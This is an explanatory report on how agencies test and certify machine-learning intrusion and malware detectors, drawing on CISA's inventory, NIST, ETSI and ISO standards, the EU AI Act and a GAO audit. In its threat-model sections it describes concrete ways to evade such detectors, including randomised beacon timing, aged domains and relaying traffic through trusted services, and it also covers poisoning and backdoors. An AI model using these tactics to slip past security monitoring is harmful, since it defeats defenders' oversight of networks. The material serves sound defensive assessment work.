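# Certifying machine-learning detectors for government cyber defence

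## What machine-learning detectors do in government networks, and what trusting one involves

A machine-learning detector is a program that labels files, network traffic or logged events as malicious or benign, using a rule that a computer worked out from past data. In most older security tools, analysts wrote the rules. Cyber-defence agencies have turned to detectors because their networks produce more records than people can read, and because attackers keep changing the tools that hand-written rules describe.

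Someone in the agency then has to decide whether to rely on the result. That decision covers the whole detector, which includes the trained model, the sensors that record an event, the parsers that split the record into fields, and the threshold above which the system raises an alert. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong label.

### From an event to an alert

Suppose an agency runs a detector at the gateway between its own network and the internet, where it examines 10 million events a day. (The agency and its figures are fictional.) One of those events is a laptop's connection to an outside server at three in the morning, the latest in a series that has gone on every ten minutes since midnight. A sensor logs the time, the two addresses and the number of bytes. A parser sorts the log entry into fields, and a further program computes *features* from them, which are the numbers that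 the model takes as its input. Three are enough to show the working:

- *a* is 1 if someone registered the server's domain name within the past 30 days, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 1.
- *r* measures how evenly spaced the connections are, from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.9.
- *k* is 1 if other machines in the agency already use the domain, and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

The model takes a weighted sum of these, *z* = 2.0*a* + 3.0*r* − 2.5*k* − 3.0, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, *s* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). For the laptop, *z* is 1.7 and *s* is about 0.85. This is above the agency's threshold of 0.80, so an analyst receives an alert.

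During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the scores fit the known labels of past events as closely as possible. Working detectors may use hundreds or thousands of features and combine them through decision trees or neural networks. These are much harder to read than a sum of three terms, but the path from event to features to score to alert is the same.

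A score of 0.85 means an 85 per cent chance that the laptop is infected only if the developers have calibrated the scores against the mix of events at this gateway. The features also discard information. New accounting software that checks for updates every ten minutes, on a domain its maker registered last week, produces the same three numbers as malware contacting its controller, so no threshold can separate the two.

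### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The older alternative is the *signature*, a fixed description of something already known, such as a string of bytes, an address that an attacker has used, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). An event either matches a signature or does not, and an analyst can read the signature, state exactly what it will catch and trace a false alarm to a single line. But because the match must be exact, a small change can evade a signature. Changing one byte of a file, for example, changes its hash.

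The laptop model uses *supervised classification*. Its developers gave the training algorithm past events labelled malicious or benign, and the algorithm found the weights that best separated the two groups. Such a model can flag a file no one has seen before if the file shares enough features with older malware. It also inherits any mistakes in the labels.

*Anomaly detection* does not need examples of malicious activity. The algorithm builds a statistical picture of ordinary activity, and the detector flags whatever departs from it. This gives the detector some chance of catching an entirely new attack, but it also flags anything else that is new, such as activity on the first day of a tax-filing season or during a department's office move. If an intruder was already inside the network when the algorithm built its picture, that picture includes the intruder's traffic as normal activity.

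An assessor can test a classifier on labelled events that its developers held back from training. But the most important attacks for testing an anomaly detector have no recorded examples, so the assessor has to stage some, and the result depends on how inventive the staged attacks are.

### What CISA uses

The clearest public examples come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend civilian federal networks. The details below come from the December 2024 edition of CISA's public inventory of its artificial intelligence (AI) uses.

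Its entry on EINSTEIN, a set of sensors that monitor traffic to and from civilian agencies, describes a system similar to the fictional gateway. The sensors give analysts terabytes of data a day. Hand-written alerts and off-the-shelf correlation tools are common, according to the entry, "but not comprehensive", and machine learning is meant to refine the alerts analysts already receive and generate more from aggregated data. A near-identical entry covers system logs.

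The task is harder for CyberSentry, a programme that monitors critical infrastructure networks. Its anomaly-alerting model processes data from office computers and operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. A false alarm in the operational systems could send engineers to a plant that is working properly, and a missed attack could damage machinery.

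CISA runs an exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which organisations send each other signs of attack in machine-readable form. A scoring tool labels the indicators that others submit with an opinion value, which reflects whether other sources corroborate the indicator, and a confidence score, which reflects how sure the submitter is that it is correct. Recipients use the scores to decide what to investigate first, so an overconfident score on a harmless address could waste time in many organisations at once. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reported that federal auditors had earlier found that this tool lacked the characteristics of AI.

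CISA lists Threat Focused Reverse Engineering for malware analysis. It combines deep learning with formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of software) to help analysts analyse malicious programs faster. It helps the people who write signatures and label training data, so it supports gateway detectors only indirectly.

It is unclear how much of this was running, despite what the descriptions suggest. Excluding one duplicate, the inventory has eleven entries, and CISA lists nine of them at the "initiation" stage, including EINSTEIN, CyberSentry and the malware work. The two in operation both serve the indicator exchange. One is the scoring tool, and the other finds personal information in submissions and queues it for human review. However, the EINSTEIN entry describes analysts as already using automated tools, so either its stage label was out of date or its description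 was premature. CISA gives no error rates for any entry.

This evidence is also dated and incomplete. DHS posted a newer department-wide inventory in January 2026, with more than 200 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS revised that inventory in July, changing the deployment status of several systems outside CISA, so a stage recorded in December 2024 may well have changed since. The DHS inventories cover only uses the department describes as "unclassified and non-sensitive", as quoted in the *Glossary* of DHS AI Explorer, a third-party guide, so detectors that protect secret networks would not appear.

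Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total covers AI of every kind and does not show how many systems look for intruders.

### How detectors go wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's ordinary mistakes. The *detection rate* is the share of malicious events that it flags. If 200 infected files cross the gateway in a month and the detector flags 180, the rate is 90 per cent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign events that it flags as malicious, such as a payroll spreadsheet that triggers an alert because it contains a macro. This rate matters a great deal because there is so much traffic. One false alarm per thousand benign events would give the fictional agency nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.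 At 0.90, the detector would stop flagging the accounting software, but it would also miss the malware with the same features.

These rates apply to events that nobody has altered to fool the detector. An attacker who knows or guesses how the detector works can change the events. *Evasion* means altering an input while the detector is in use so that the detector misclassifies it. The malware on the laptop could wait a random interval between calls, which might lower the regularity feature *r* from 0.9 to 0.5. The sum *z* would then fall to 0.5 and the score to about 0.62, well under the threshold. The malware would still reach its controller, losing only the regular timing of its calls.

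*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data, labels or updates so that the resulting model makes errors. For example, an attacker could upload malicious files marked "harmless" to a public collection from which the agency draws its training set. Attackers can also use corrections from users. CISA's tool for finding personal information learns from the feedback of analysts and privacy experts, and anyone who can influence the feedback in such a system can influence the model. This does not show that anyone has done so at CISA.

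A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a chosen pattern in the input. A detector with a backdoor might catch malware at its usual rate but pass any file that contains a particular string of characters. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the finished model file. An ordinary accuracy test will usually miss it, because the test files do not contain the string.

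Other failures need no attacker. *Drift* is change over time in the data a detector sees, which makes its training less relevant. If an agency moves its files to a cloud service, large nightly uploads that used to be a good sign of theft become routine, and a model trained before the move will flag them all. *Faulty logic* is a decision rule that gives right answers in tests for reasons that do not hold in operation. For example, if every benign file in the training set came from one software company, the algorithm may learn to use that company's name as its main sign that a file is safe. It will score very well on test files from the same source, but at the gateway it will flag harmless programs from other makers. An attacker who discovers the rule can easily evade detection by pasting the company's name into malware.

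### Validating an input and validating a model

*Input validation* means checking that data reaching the detector are authentic, complete, well formed and of a kind the model was built for. Suppose a sensor update changes the unit for reported traffic from bytes to kilobytes. Every record still parses and nothing crashes, but a feature that measures outgoing data is now a thousand times too small, so the unchanged model treats a large theft like a short email. A check on the plausible range of that field would catch the fault within minutes.

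Model validation is separate from input validation. Before the agency relies on a model, developers or assessors establish that it is accurate enough for its intended purpose on data like the data it will process. They do this over a collection of events and repeat it when the model changes. Input validation runs on live data for as long as the detector is operating.

Success at checking the input data is weak evidence that the model is reliable, and the reverse is also true. Malware that calls home at random intervals produces authentic, complete and well-formed traffic, so it passes every input check and still evades the model. Even a model with excellent validation results is of little use if the sensor changes its units.

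### Testing, certification and authorization

When a detector is said to have "passed", the word can cover three separate acts, often performed by different people, although in everyday speech it just means that the system is approved.

A laboratory might test the gateway detector and find that it flagged 940 of 1,000 malicious files and 12 of 100,000 benign ones. These measurements alone cannot establish whether that performance is good enough.

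*Certification* is a documented decision by an accountable body that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. A malware detector's certificate might cover Windows programs arriving through one type of sensor, require a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, and lapse when the developers retrain the model. If the certificate didn't state its conditions, a reader could assume it also covered phone apps or next year's malware.

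*Authorization* is an agency official's formal acceptance of a system's risk, which allows it to operate. US agencies call this an "authority to operate". According to DHS AI Explorer, it also indicates that the system has undergone a security assessment. An official may reasonably authorize a detector with known weaknesses if it only sends alerts to analysts and the traffic would otherwise go unexamined. An official may also reject a certified detector because its failure would do too much harm. Even if a security assessment establishes that outsiders cannot break into the server running the model, it may not establish whether the model has learned anything sensible about malware.

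On 29 September 2026, an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". It left the legal definition of AI and earlier documents unchanged, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. This is why the new term appears in titles such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and in the names of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Super Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA). ExecutiveGov's account of recent federal guidance mentions both centers.

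### Three questions for an assessor

An assessor who has to recommend for or against a detector can sort the evidence under three questions.

*Are the inputs sound?* This question covers both the training data and the data the model receives each day. It comes first because the other answers depend on it. For example, a high score on a test set with wrong labels shows only that the model reproduces the labelling errors.

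To judge whether the detector's logic is sound, the assessor needs to know why it gets its right answers and whether those reasons will still hold at this agency's gateway. An accuracy figure alone cannot show this, since the model that relied on a company's name also had excellent accuracy.

Trusting a detector depends partly on whether it can withstand deception. Unlike most software, a detector faces people who want it to fail and who can try again after each attempt. A test on last year's malware is therefore weak evidence of what they will do once the detector is deployed.

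The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that work on one of these questions often undoes work on another. Techniques that make a model harder to deceive tend to stop it from using patterns that attackers can manipulate, and some of those patterns are useful. CSET gives the example of an antivirus system that has to keep adapting as malware evolves. Its developer can supervise it closely and harden it against deception, but then it becomes worse at detecting new malware. Dropping the regularity feature from the gateway model would make random delays useless to the attacker, but the model would also miss malware that doesn't use them.

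CSET claims that hardening often reduces accuracy, but the loss may be small in some cases, so it should be measured for each detector. This trade-off also gives an assessor a reason to insist that the accuracy figures and the results under attack come from the same version of the model at the same threshold. Otherwise, a supplier with two versions could report the best results from each.

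## What existing standards require, and what none of them certifies

To certify the gateway detector, an assessor needs written requirements to check it against. A requirement such as "The detector shall be accurate" is too vague for any detector to fail. A usable requirement specifies a measurement, the data for it and the result needed to pass. For example, the detector might have to catch at least 90 per cent of Windows malware first seen in the past three months, with no more than one false alarm per 10,000 benign files.

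Governments and standards bodies have published many documents on the security of machine learning, some of which are law. None of those discussed here sets a pass mark of that kind for a detector. They mostly cover how people build, document, secure and monitor a system, so an agency could comply with all of them and still not know how many intruders its detector misses.

### NIST's catalogue of attacks

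*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), a taxonomy NIST published in March 2025, is the most detailed US reference on deceiving a model. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

This gives an assessor most of a threat model for the malware that waits a random interval between calls to its controller. The target is a predictive system, meaning one that assigns labels or scores. The attack comes after deployment, and the attacker wants the system to assign a wrong label. He can change the timing of his own traffic but nothing inside the agency, and he may know nothing about the model's weights. If he knew the weights, he could calculate how much randomness he needs to stay under the threshold, so the assessor would have to plan a harder test.

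Besides evasion, poisoning and backdoors, the taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks and model extraction, both of which an assessor will miss by testing only for wrong labels. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that take the model unusually long to process. The gateway handles about 116 events a second on average, so a modest slowdown could leave it with a growing queue of unexamined traffic. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy, and can then practise attacks on the copy in private.

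Vassilev and colleagues report that the better-supported defences against evasion tend to reduce accuracy and require more computing time. The open problems they list include theoretical limits on robustness and the difficulty of evaluating defences. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. Their advice is voluntary and has no legal force.

They also exclude failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The model that learned to treat one software company's name as a sign of safety might flag harmless programs for months, but the taxonomy would not cover it until someone pasted the name into malware.

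### The draft Cyber AI Profile

A second NIST document, the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with AI as a defensive tool. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary guide that divides an organisation's security work into 106 desired outcomes, or subcategories. For each outcome, the draft has separate columns of advice on securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

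The gateway detector belongs in two of these columns because it helps defend the network and is also an AI system that an intruder has reason to attack. An assessor who read only the Defend column would miss some of the most useful advice on training data and testing.

Three of the Defend entries show how far the draft goes towards a requirement:

- Under GV.OC-05, on the services an organisation depends on, Megas and colleagues recommend human review, together with "confidence thresholds" for deciding when staff can act on an AI system's output. They do not suggest a threshold or a way to choose one. The fictional agency's 0.80 would comply, and so would 0.20.
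- Under ID.RA-05, on assessing risk, organisations should keep evaluating AI defences to ensure they are "sufficiently mature to use for their intended purpose before deployment". The entry has no scale of maturity. Its footnote offers a Google Cloud blog post about AI-powered threat intelligence as an example of technology readiness.
- Under ID.IM-01, on learning from evaluations, they suggest comparing measures such as "precision/recall, drift rates" with the organisation's security goals. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of alerts that are truly malicious. Again, the organisation sets the goals.

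The third entry includes a warning about the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number: F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose 900 malicious events cross the gateway in a month. One version of the detector flags 810 of them and raises 540 false alarms, for a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6. Another flags 540 and raises 60 false alarms, for a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, but the first misses 90 malicious events and the second misses 360. An agency that mainly fears a missed intrusion would want the first, while one with two analysts on duty might have to accept the second because it raises fewer false alarms. Megas and colleagues accordingly advise organisations to choose measures that match their goals.

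The draft also ranks each outcome from 1 (high priority) to 3 ("foundational"). In the Defend column, measuring performance gets a 3, while legal and contractual compliance gets a 1. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and warn that "foundational" does not mean low priority, so it would be unfair to read too much into the difference. But an agency that worked through the list in order of rank could deploy its detector well before it reached the advice on evaluating one.

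#### Inputs, logic and deception in the draft

The draft is strongest on input data. It gives data inventories top priority in both the Secure and Defend columns. Under Secure, it advises recording where training data came from and tracking the changes that software makes to the data in memory during training. Tracking these changes matters because a training script could silently drop every record with a missing field, and even a complete archive of the original log files would not show which records the model learned from.

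Megas and colleagues also give deception high priority. They advise defenders to add evasion and other attacks on models to their vulnerability management, the routine of finding, recording and fixing weaknesses. Under this advice, the agency would record the gateway's weakness to random delays and make someone responsible for it. This process would not determine how much evasion the agency can tolerate, or how hard an assessor should try to evade the detector before giving up.

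The advice on faulty logic is less detailed. It says that users should understand how an AI system makes decisions and what to do when it makes a mistake. It also says that evaluators should consider biases in their test data, because accuracy often gives an incomplete picture of performance. A careful evaluator who followed this advice might notice that all the benign files came from one company, but the entry describes no test that would expose the rule the model had learned from them.

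Under ID.RA-07, on managing changes, Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. If they are right, a certificate for the gateway detector can cover only the version the assessor tested. A supplier who retrains the model every week would need either a new certificate each week or an agreed set of automated tests that each new version must pass.

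#### Is there a newer version?

The draft Cyber AI Profile dates from 16 December 2025. NIST has since renamed the project "Cyber SI Profile", following the September order on "super intelligence", but had not replaced the draft by autumn 2026. At that time the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and linked only to the December draft. The order does not oblige agencies to revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, which would explain why the draft still has its old title.

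Progress has been slow, perhaps because so many people responded. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, reported more than 1,400 comments, which staff were still analysing. NIST held two more sessions in May. When the draft came out, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reported that the agency planned to publish the next version, the "initial public draft", during 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) then shows a possible second public draft before the final text. An assessor who cites the profile today should give the date of the draft, since Megas and colleagues consider significant changes possible.

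The draft profile is voluntary, but a legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether an organisation took reasonable care. This prediction is plausible because courts and auditors often need an outside account of good practice. The profile would then be a benchmark for diligence, and an agency could show that it had considered every entry and still have a poor detector.

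### Security controls and authorization

US agencies have firmer obligations under NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard that an organisation must put in place, such as restricting who can change a system's settings. Federal rules require civilian agencies to select controls from the catalogue, and the official who authorises a system relies on an assessment of those controls.

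Some existing controls already apply to a detector. SI-10 covers the validity of information inputs, including whether values have the right format and fall in an acceptable range. Such a check could catch the sensor update that reported kilobytes instead of bytes, if someone had set a sensible range for that field. CM-3 covers change control. An agency could satisfy it by reviewing, approving and recording each retraining of the model, even if an approved version caught fewer intruders than the one before it.

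NIST is developing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. An overlay is a selection of controls with added instructions for a particular kind of system. Megas and colleagues list planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI is the closest match for the gateway detector. The series was still in development in December 2025, when Megas and colleagues announced an update on it for a workshop the following month.

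The overlays may eventually have more practical effect than the profile, because agencies already have assessors, forms and deadlines for 800-53 controls. They would also follow the catalogue's approach, in which an assessor can establish that the agency has a procedure for testing its model and that staff follow it. The authorizing official would still have to decide whether a detection rate of 85 per cent is enough.

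### British, European and international standards

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first published its *Machine Learning Principles* in 2022 and later revised them. They are voluntary guidance for people who build and run machine-learning systems, from design to decommissioning. The NCSC advises developers to secure their supply chain and sanitise the data that reach a model in use. It also advises them to guard against deception by modelling the threats to the system and limiting what an adversary can learn about it.

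The principles also cover continual learning, in which a model keeps updating from the data it processes in operation. This would appeal to any agency whose attackers keep changing their tools. But an intruder could use that data to influence what the gateway model learns, and each update would also produce a different model from the one that was certified. The NCSC sets no minimum performance for the system before or after an update.

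EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed it from a voluntary British government code of practice and published it as a European Standard around the start of 2026. It has 13 principles, each with specific provisions. Many provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement in standards, so an assessor can check them one at a time.

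Among other things, the standard requires developers to document their data and models and to test a model before release, so an assessor can ask for evidence of both. The gateway's supplier would fail if it could not produce a test report, but a report showing a detection rate of 60 per cent would meet the requirement to test. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, and an agency could make it a contract term in its next procurement.

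ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, take a more mathematical approach to robustness in ISO/IEC 24029, which covers neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of methods, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to establish properties of a network. One such property is stability, meaning that the output stays the same across a defined range of inputs. Another is relevance, which concerns how much each input contributes to the output. A relevance check might show that a company's name had too much influence on a malware classifier's output. ISO and IEC have also worked on a third part, about statistical methods.

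The standard covers only neural networks, so it does not apply to a detector built from decision trees or to the three-term sum in the worked example. The user also has to supply the range of inputs, so a supplier could correctly report a proof that its network is stable when one byte of a file changes, even though a real attacker would change thousands.

ISO/IEC 42119, a newer series on testing AI, covers more than neural networks. It adapts established software testing practice to systems whose correct output is often uncertain. This should help different laboratories plan and report their tests in comparable ways. Neither series specifies what error rate an agency should accept at a network gateway.

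### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, and its Article 15 comes closer to regulating performance than any of the guidance above. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to assess it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also protect against poisoned data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Article 10 covers the quality of training and test data.

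The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number. This is reasonable for a law that covers systems as different as exam-marking software and controls for a water supply, but it leaves the provider to justify its own figure. The duty to declare accuracy would still help a buyer such as the fictional agency compare suppliers, if they measured accuracy in the same way and on similar data.

Most government detectors would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A detector an intelligence service built for its own secret network is therefore outside the Act. The exclusion is less clear for a tax office's gateway, and it would not cover a commercial product also sold to banks.

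The Act does not generally treat malware classifiers within its scope as high-risk, at least under the category most likely to cover them, which is safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and major digital services. Under recital 55, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components", even though a failure of cyber defence in a power company could be dangerous.

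A detector in a pumping station might be an exception if it reads pressure sensors as well as network traffic and closes a valve when it finds something abnormal. Its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity, and the provider would struggle to argue that it has nothing to do with physical safety. Because the classification depends on a system's purpose, two products with the same underlying model could have different legal duties.

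Even if a detector were classified as high-risk, an outside examiner would not necessarily assess it. For critical infrastructure, the Act as adopted lets providers assess their own conformity through internal checks. A false declaration of conformity has legal consequences, but the declaration is not an independent finding that the detector works.

### An audit of a CISA tool

An outside examination of this kind at CISA shows how much an assessor can learn without a pass mark. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity. GAO's auditors examined the tool that checks submissions to CISA's indicator exchange for personal information.

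The tool does not detect malware, but if it misses a name or an email address, CISA could pass someone's personal details to the many organisations that receive the indicators.

GAO compared DHS's work on the tool with 11 practices from its AI accountability framework, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. It found that DHS had fully implemented four, partly implemented five and not implemented two. The two it had not implemented were documenting the sources of the data used to develop the tool and assessing whether those data were reliable.

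These gaps are serious because they undermine whatever else the agency knew about the tool. If no one knows where the development data came from, no one can tell whether they resemble the submissions CISA receives or whether someone had a chance to tamper with them, so even a high accuracy figure would be hard to interpret. But the audit did not establish that the tool performed badly, and the tool might have been finding nearly every email address.

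GAO also found that CISA's indicator-scoring tool was not AI. An agency that cannot reliably tell which of its systems use machine learning will have trouble applying any of these standards, because the first step in each is to identify the systems it covers.

DHS agreed to carry out GAO's eight recommendations, which included documenting the data sources and checking the accuracy of the inventory. Before relying on the tool, an assessor would need to read the completed documents to judge the quality of the data.

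### What a certificate can cover

Better documentation would make such an audit easier. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards for Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a security section to model cards, which briefly describe a model's purpose and performance, and to datasheets, the equivalent for datasets. Developers often leave security out of both of these common formats. For the gateway detector, the section could record who could change the training labels, which attacks the developers tried, and which version of the model they attacked. The next assessor could then repeat the tests, which the phrase "tested for robustness" alone is too vague to allow. A supplier can still fill in a form carelessly, so the assessor would need to check some entries against the underlying records.

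ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. Accredited auditors inspect the organisation and certify that it conforms. For a buyer, this is some evidence that the supplier will notice problems and correct them. The audit does not test how well a detector works, so a supplier whose detector catches 50 per cent of malware can hold the same certificate as one whose detector catches 95 per cent.

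The commercial antivirus market does have certificates for measured performance. Laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany run products against collections of malicious and harmless files and certify those that score well enough. This is the nearest thing to a pass mark for a detector, and it shows that a body can set one. But the laboratory chooses the files and the conditions, so its certificate would be much less relevant to a model that analyses the timing of connections at one agency's gateway than to a product that scans ordinary office computers.

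None of the government guidance, laws or formal standards described here fills that gap. The agency can borrow their procedures for recording data, controlling changes and planning tests, and can require some of them by contract. But it will have to write the performance requirement itself, including the kinds of attack the detector must withstand and the number of errors its analysts can handle.

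## Stating the claim to be certified: task, attacker and tolerable error

Suppose the supplier of the gateway detector asks for certification of the claim that it is "99.9 per cent accurate and robust against advanced threats". No test could disprove this claim, because the supplier has not said which traffic the figure covers or which threats count as advanced. The figure is also unimpressive. If 100 of the gateway's 10 million daily events are malicious, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

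An assessor could replace it with a claim that can fail:

> From January to March 2027, version 4.2 of the detector, at a threshold of 0.80, will examine outbound connections from office computers at the agency's main gateway. It will flag at least 90 per cent of connections from malware to its controller and no more than 0.001 per cent of benign connections. It will still flag at least 70 per cent of the malware connections after an attacker who can change only his own traffic has spent ten working days trying to disguise them. Every alert will go to an analyst, and the detector will block nothing by itself.

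Naming the task settles what data the detector must work from. Husák, Manoj and Kumar, in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* (2024), found that many research papers name only the test dataset, not the data the detector would process in operation. KDD'99, an old public dataset that researchers still use, records the number of login attempts. Encryption now hides most of that information from anyone watching the network, so a model that relies on it would need logs from the target machine and could not work at a gateway.

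The network matters because results transfer badly from one network to another. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes careful studies that contradict each other about which algorithm is best. In one, random forests (collections of decision trees) reached 99.9 per cent accuracy and two kinds of neural network reached 98, while in others neural networks did best. Le attributes the disagreement more to the design of the tests than to the algorithms, and advises researchers to state the population to which a result applies. A supplier with figures from a university network would have to explain why they should hold on a tax office's network.

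The three-month period is a guess. Husák and colleagues knew of no long-term measurements showing whether to retrain a detector monthly or yearly, so a cautious agency would start with a short period and extend it if the detector continued to perform well.

How much harm a mistake does depends on what happens after the alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when intruders are rare, acting on every alert is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. A false alert might take up ten minutes of an analyst's time. If the detector disconnected the laptop instead, the same error could stop someone from paying pensions for a morning, and the agency would need a much lower limit on false alerts.

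### The attacker in the claim

Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), described an attacker by his goal, his knowledge of the system and his capability to change the data. In their security example, malware in PDF files, the attacker could add material to a file but not remove any, since removal might break the malware. They also compared an attacker who knew everything about the detector with one who had to train a substitute detector on files he had collected.

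At the gateway, the attacker's goal might be to keep malware in contact with its controller for three months without triggering an alert. He knows which commercial product the agency uses and can buy a copy, but he does not know the agency's threshold and cannot see its alerts. He can change the timing, size and destination of his own traffic, but he cannot change anything inside the agency.

An attacker with these capabilities can defeat the three-feature model from the laptop example. If he registers a domain and waits 31 days before using it, feature *a* falls from 1 to 0 and the score falls from 0.85 to about 0.43. If he also relays the traffic through a file-sharing service that other machines in the agency already use, *k* rises to 1 and the score falls to about 0.06. Neither step requires knowledge of machine learning. An assessor who let the attacker vary only his timing would miss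 both steps, and might certify the detector against an attacker much less patient than a real intruder.

To find such gaps, the assessor can compare the threat model with ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access to a model or preparing an attack on it. In one of its case studies, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a model similar to their own detector of malware traffic, then adjusted samples until the model failed to detect them. The gateway attacker can buy the product and do the same, so this technique belongs in the threat model. The assessor could leave poisoning out of this claim if a separate check covers it. ATLAS is less useful for deciding how likely each technique is, and it can't include attacks that nobody has reported.

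Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that these attacks are impractical, especially against detectors that keep changing. In the CSET brief *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), Hoffman expects attackers to probe constantly, learn from one another and eventually evade even accurate systems. Computing a precise change that will fool an unfamiliar model may well be difficult, but an attacker can easily wait a month before using a domain. The threat model should therefore include simple tricks like this, whether or not more elaborate attacks are practical.

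### Rare attacks and false alerts

The limit of one false alert per 100,000 benign connections is strict because the *base rate*, the share of all events that are malicious, is low. At the gateway it is 100 in 10 million, or 0.001 per cent.

A detector that flags 99 per cent of malicious events and only 0.1 per cent of benign ones can still have a precision of about 1 per cent, meaning that about one alert in a hundred is malicious. If there are 100 malicious events and about 10 million benign ones each day, the detector raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need nearly 1,700 hours to clear one day's queue.

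Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general formula. If *π* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Cutting *f* to 0.001 per cent leaves about 100 false alerts a day and raises precision to about 50 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision, the detector could produce only 11 false alerts a day. Improving the detection rate hardly raises precision, because in the original example even a perfect rate would add only one true alert a day, while the 10,000 false alerts would remain.

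Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calculated what share of a detector's alerts would be real at a small site with a few dozen users. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of alerts would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70 per cent would reduce that share only to 58 per cent. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent of alerts would be real even if the detector missed nothing.

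The lowest precision people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. If analysts are similar, even the gateway's limit of 0.001 per cent may be too high.

Axelsson also had to decide how much data makes up one event, and he acknowledged that different attacks might need different units. The infected laptop connects to its controller every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, so one machine could generate more malicious connections than the 100 assumed for the whole agency. A detector that flagged only one of these connections would expose the intrusion, but if detection were measured per connection, the other 143 would be scored as misses. An agency that mainly wants to find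 infected machines could treat each machine's activity over a day as one event, but it would then need to recalculate all these figures.

Nobody knows the true base rate at a real gateway, because undetected attacks don't appear in the count. If there were only 10 malicious events a day, precision at the 0.001 per cent false-positive limit would fall from 50 to about 9 per cent with no change in the detector. The claim therefore limits the false-positive rate, which the agency can measure, rather than specifying a level of precision.

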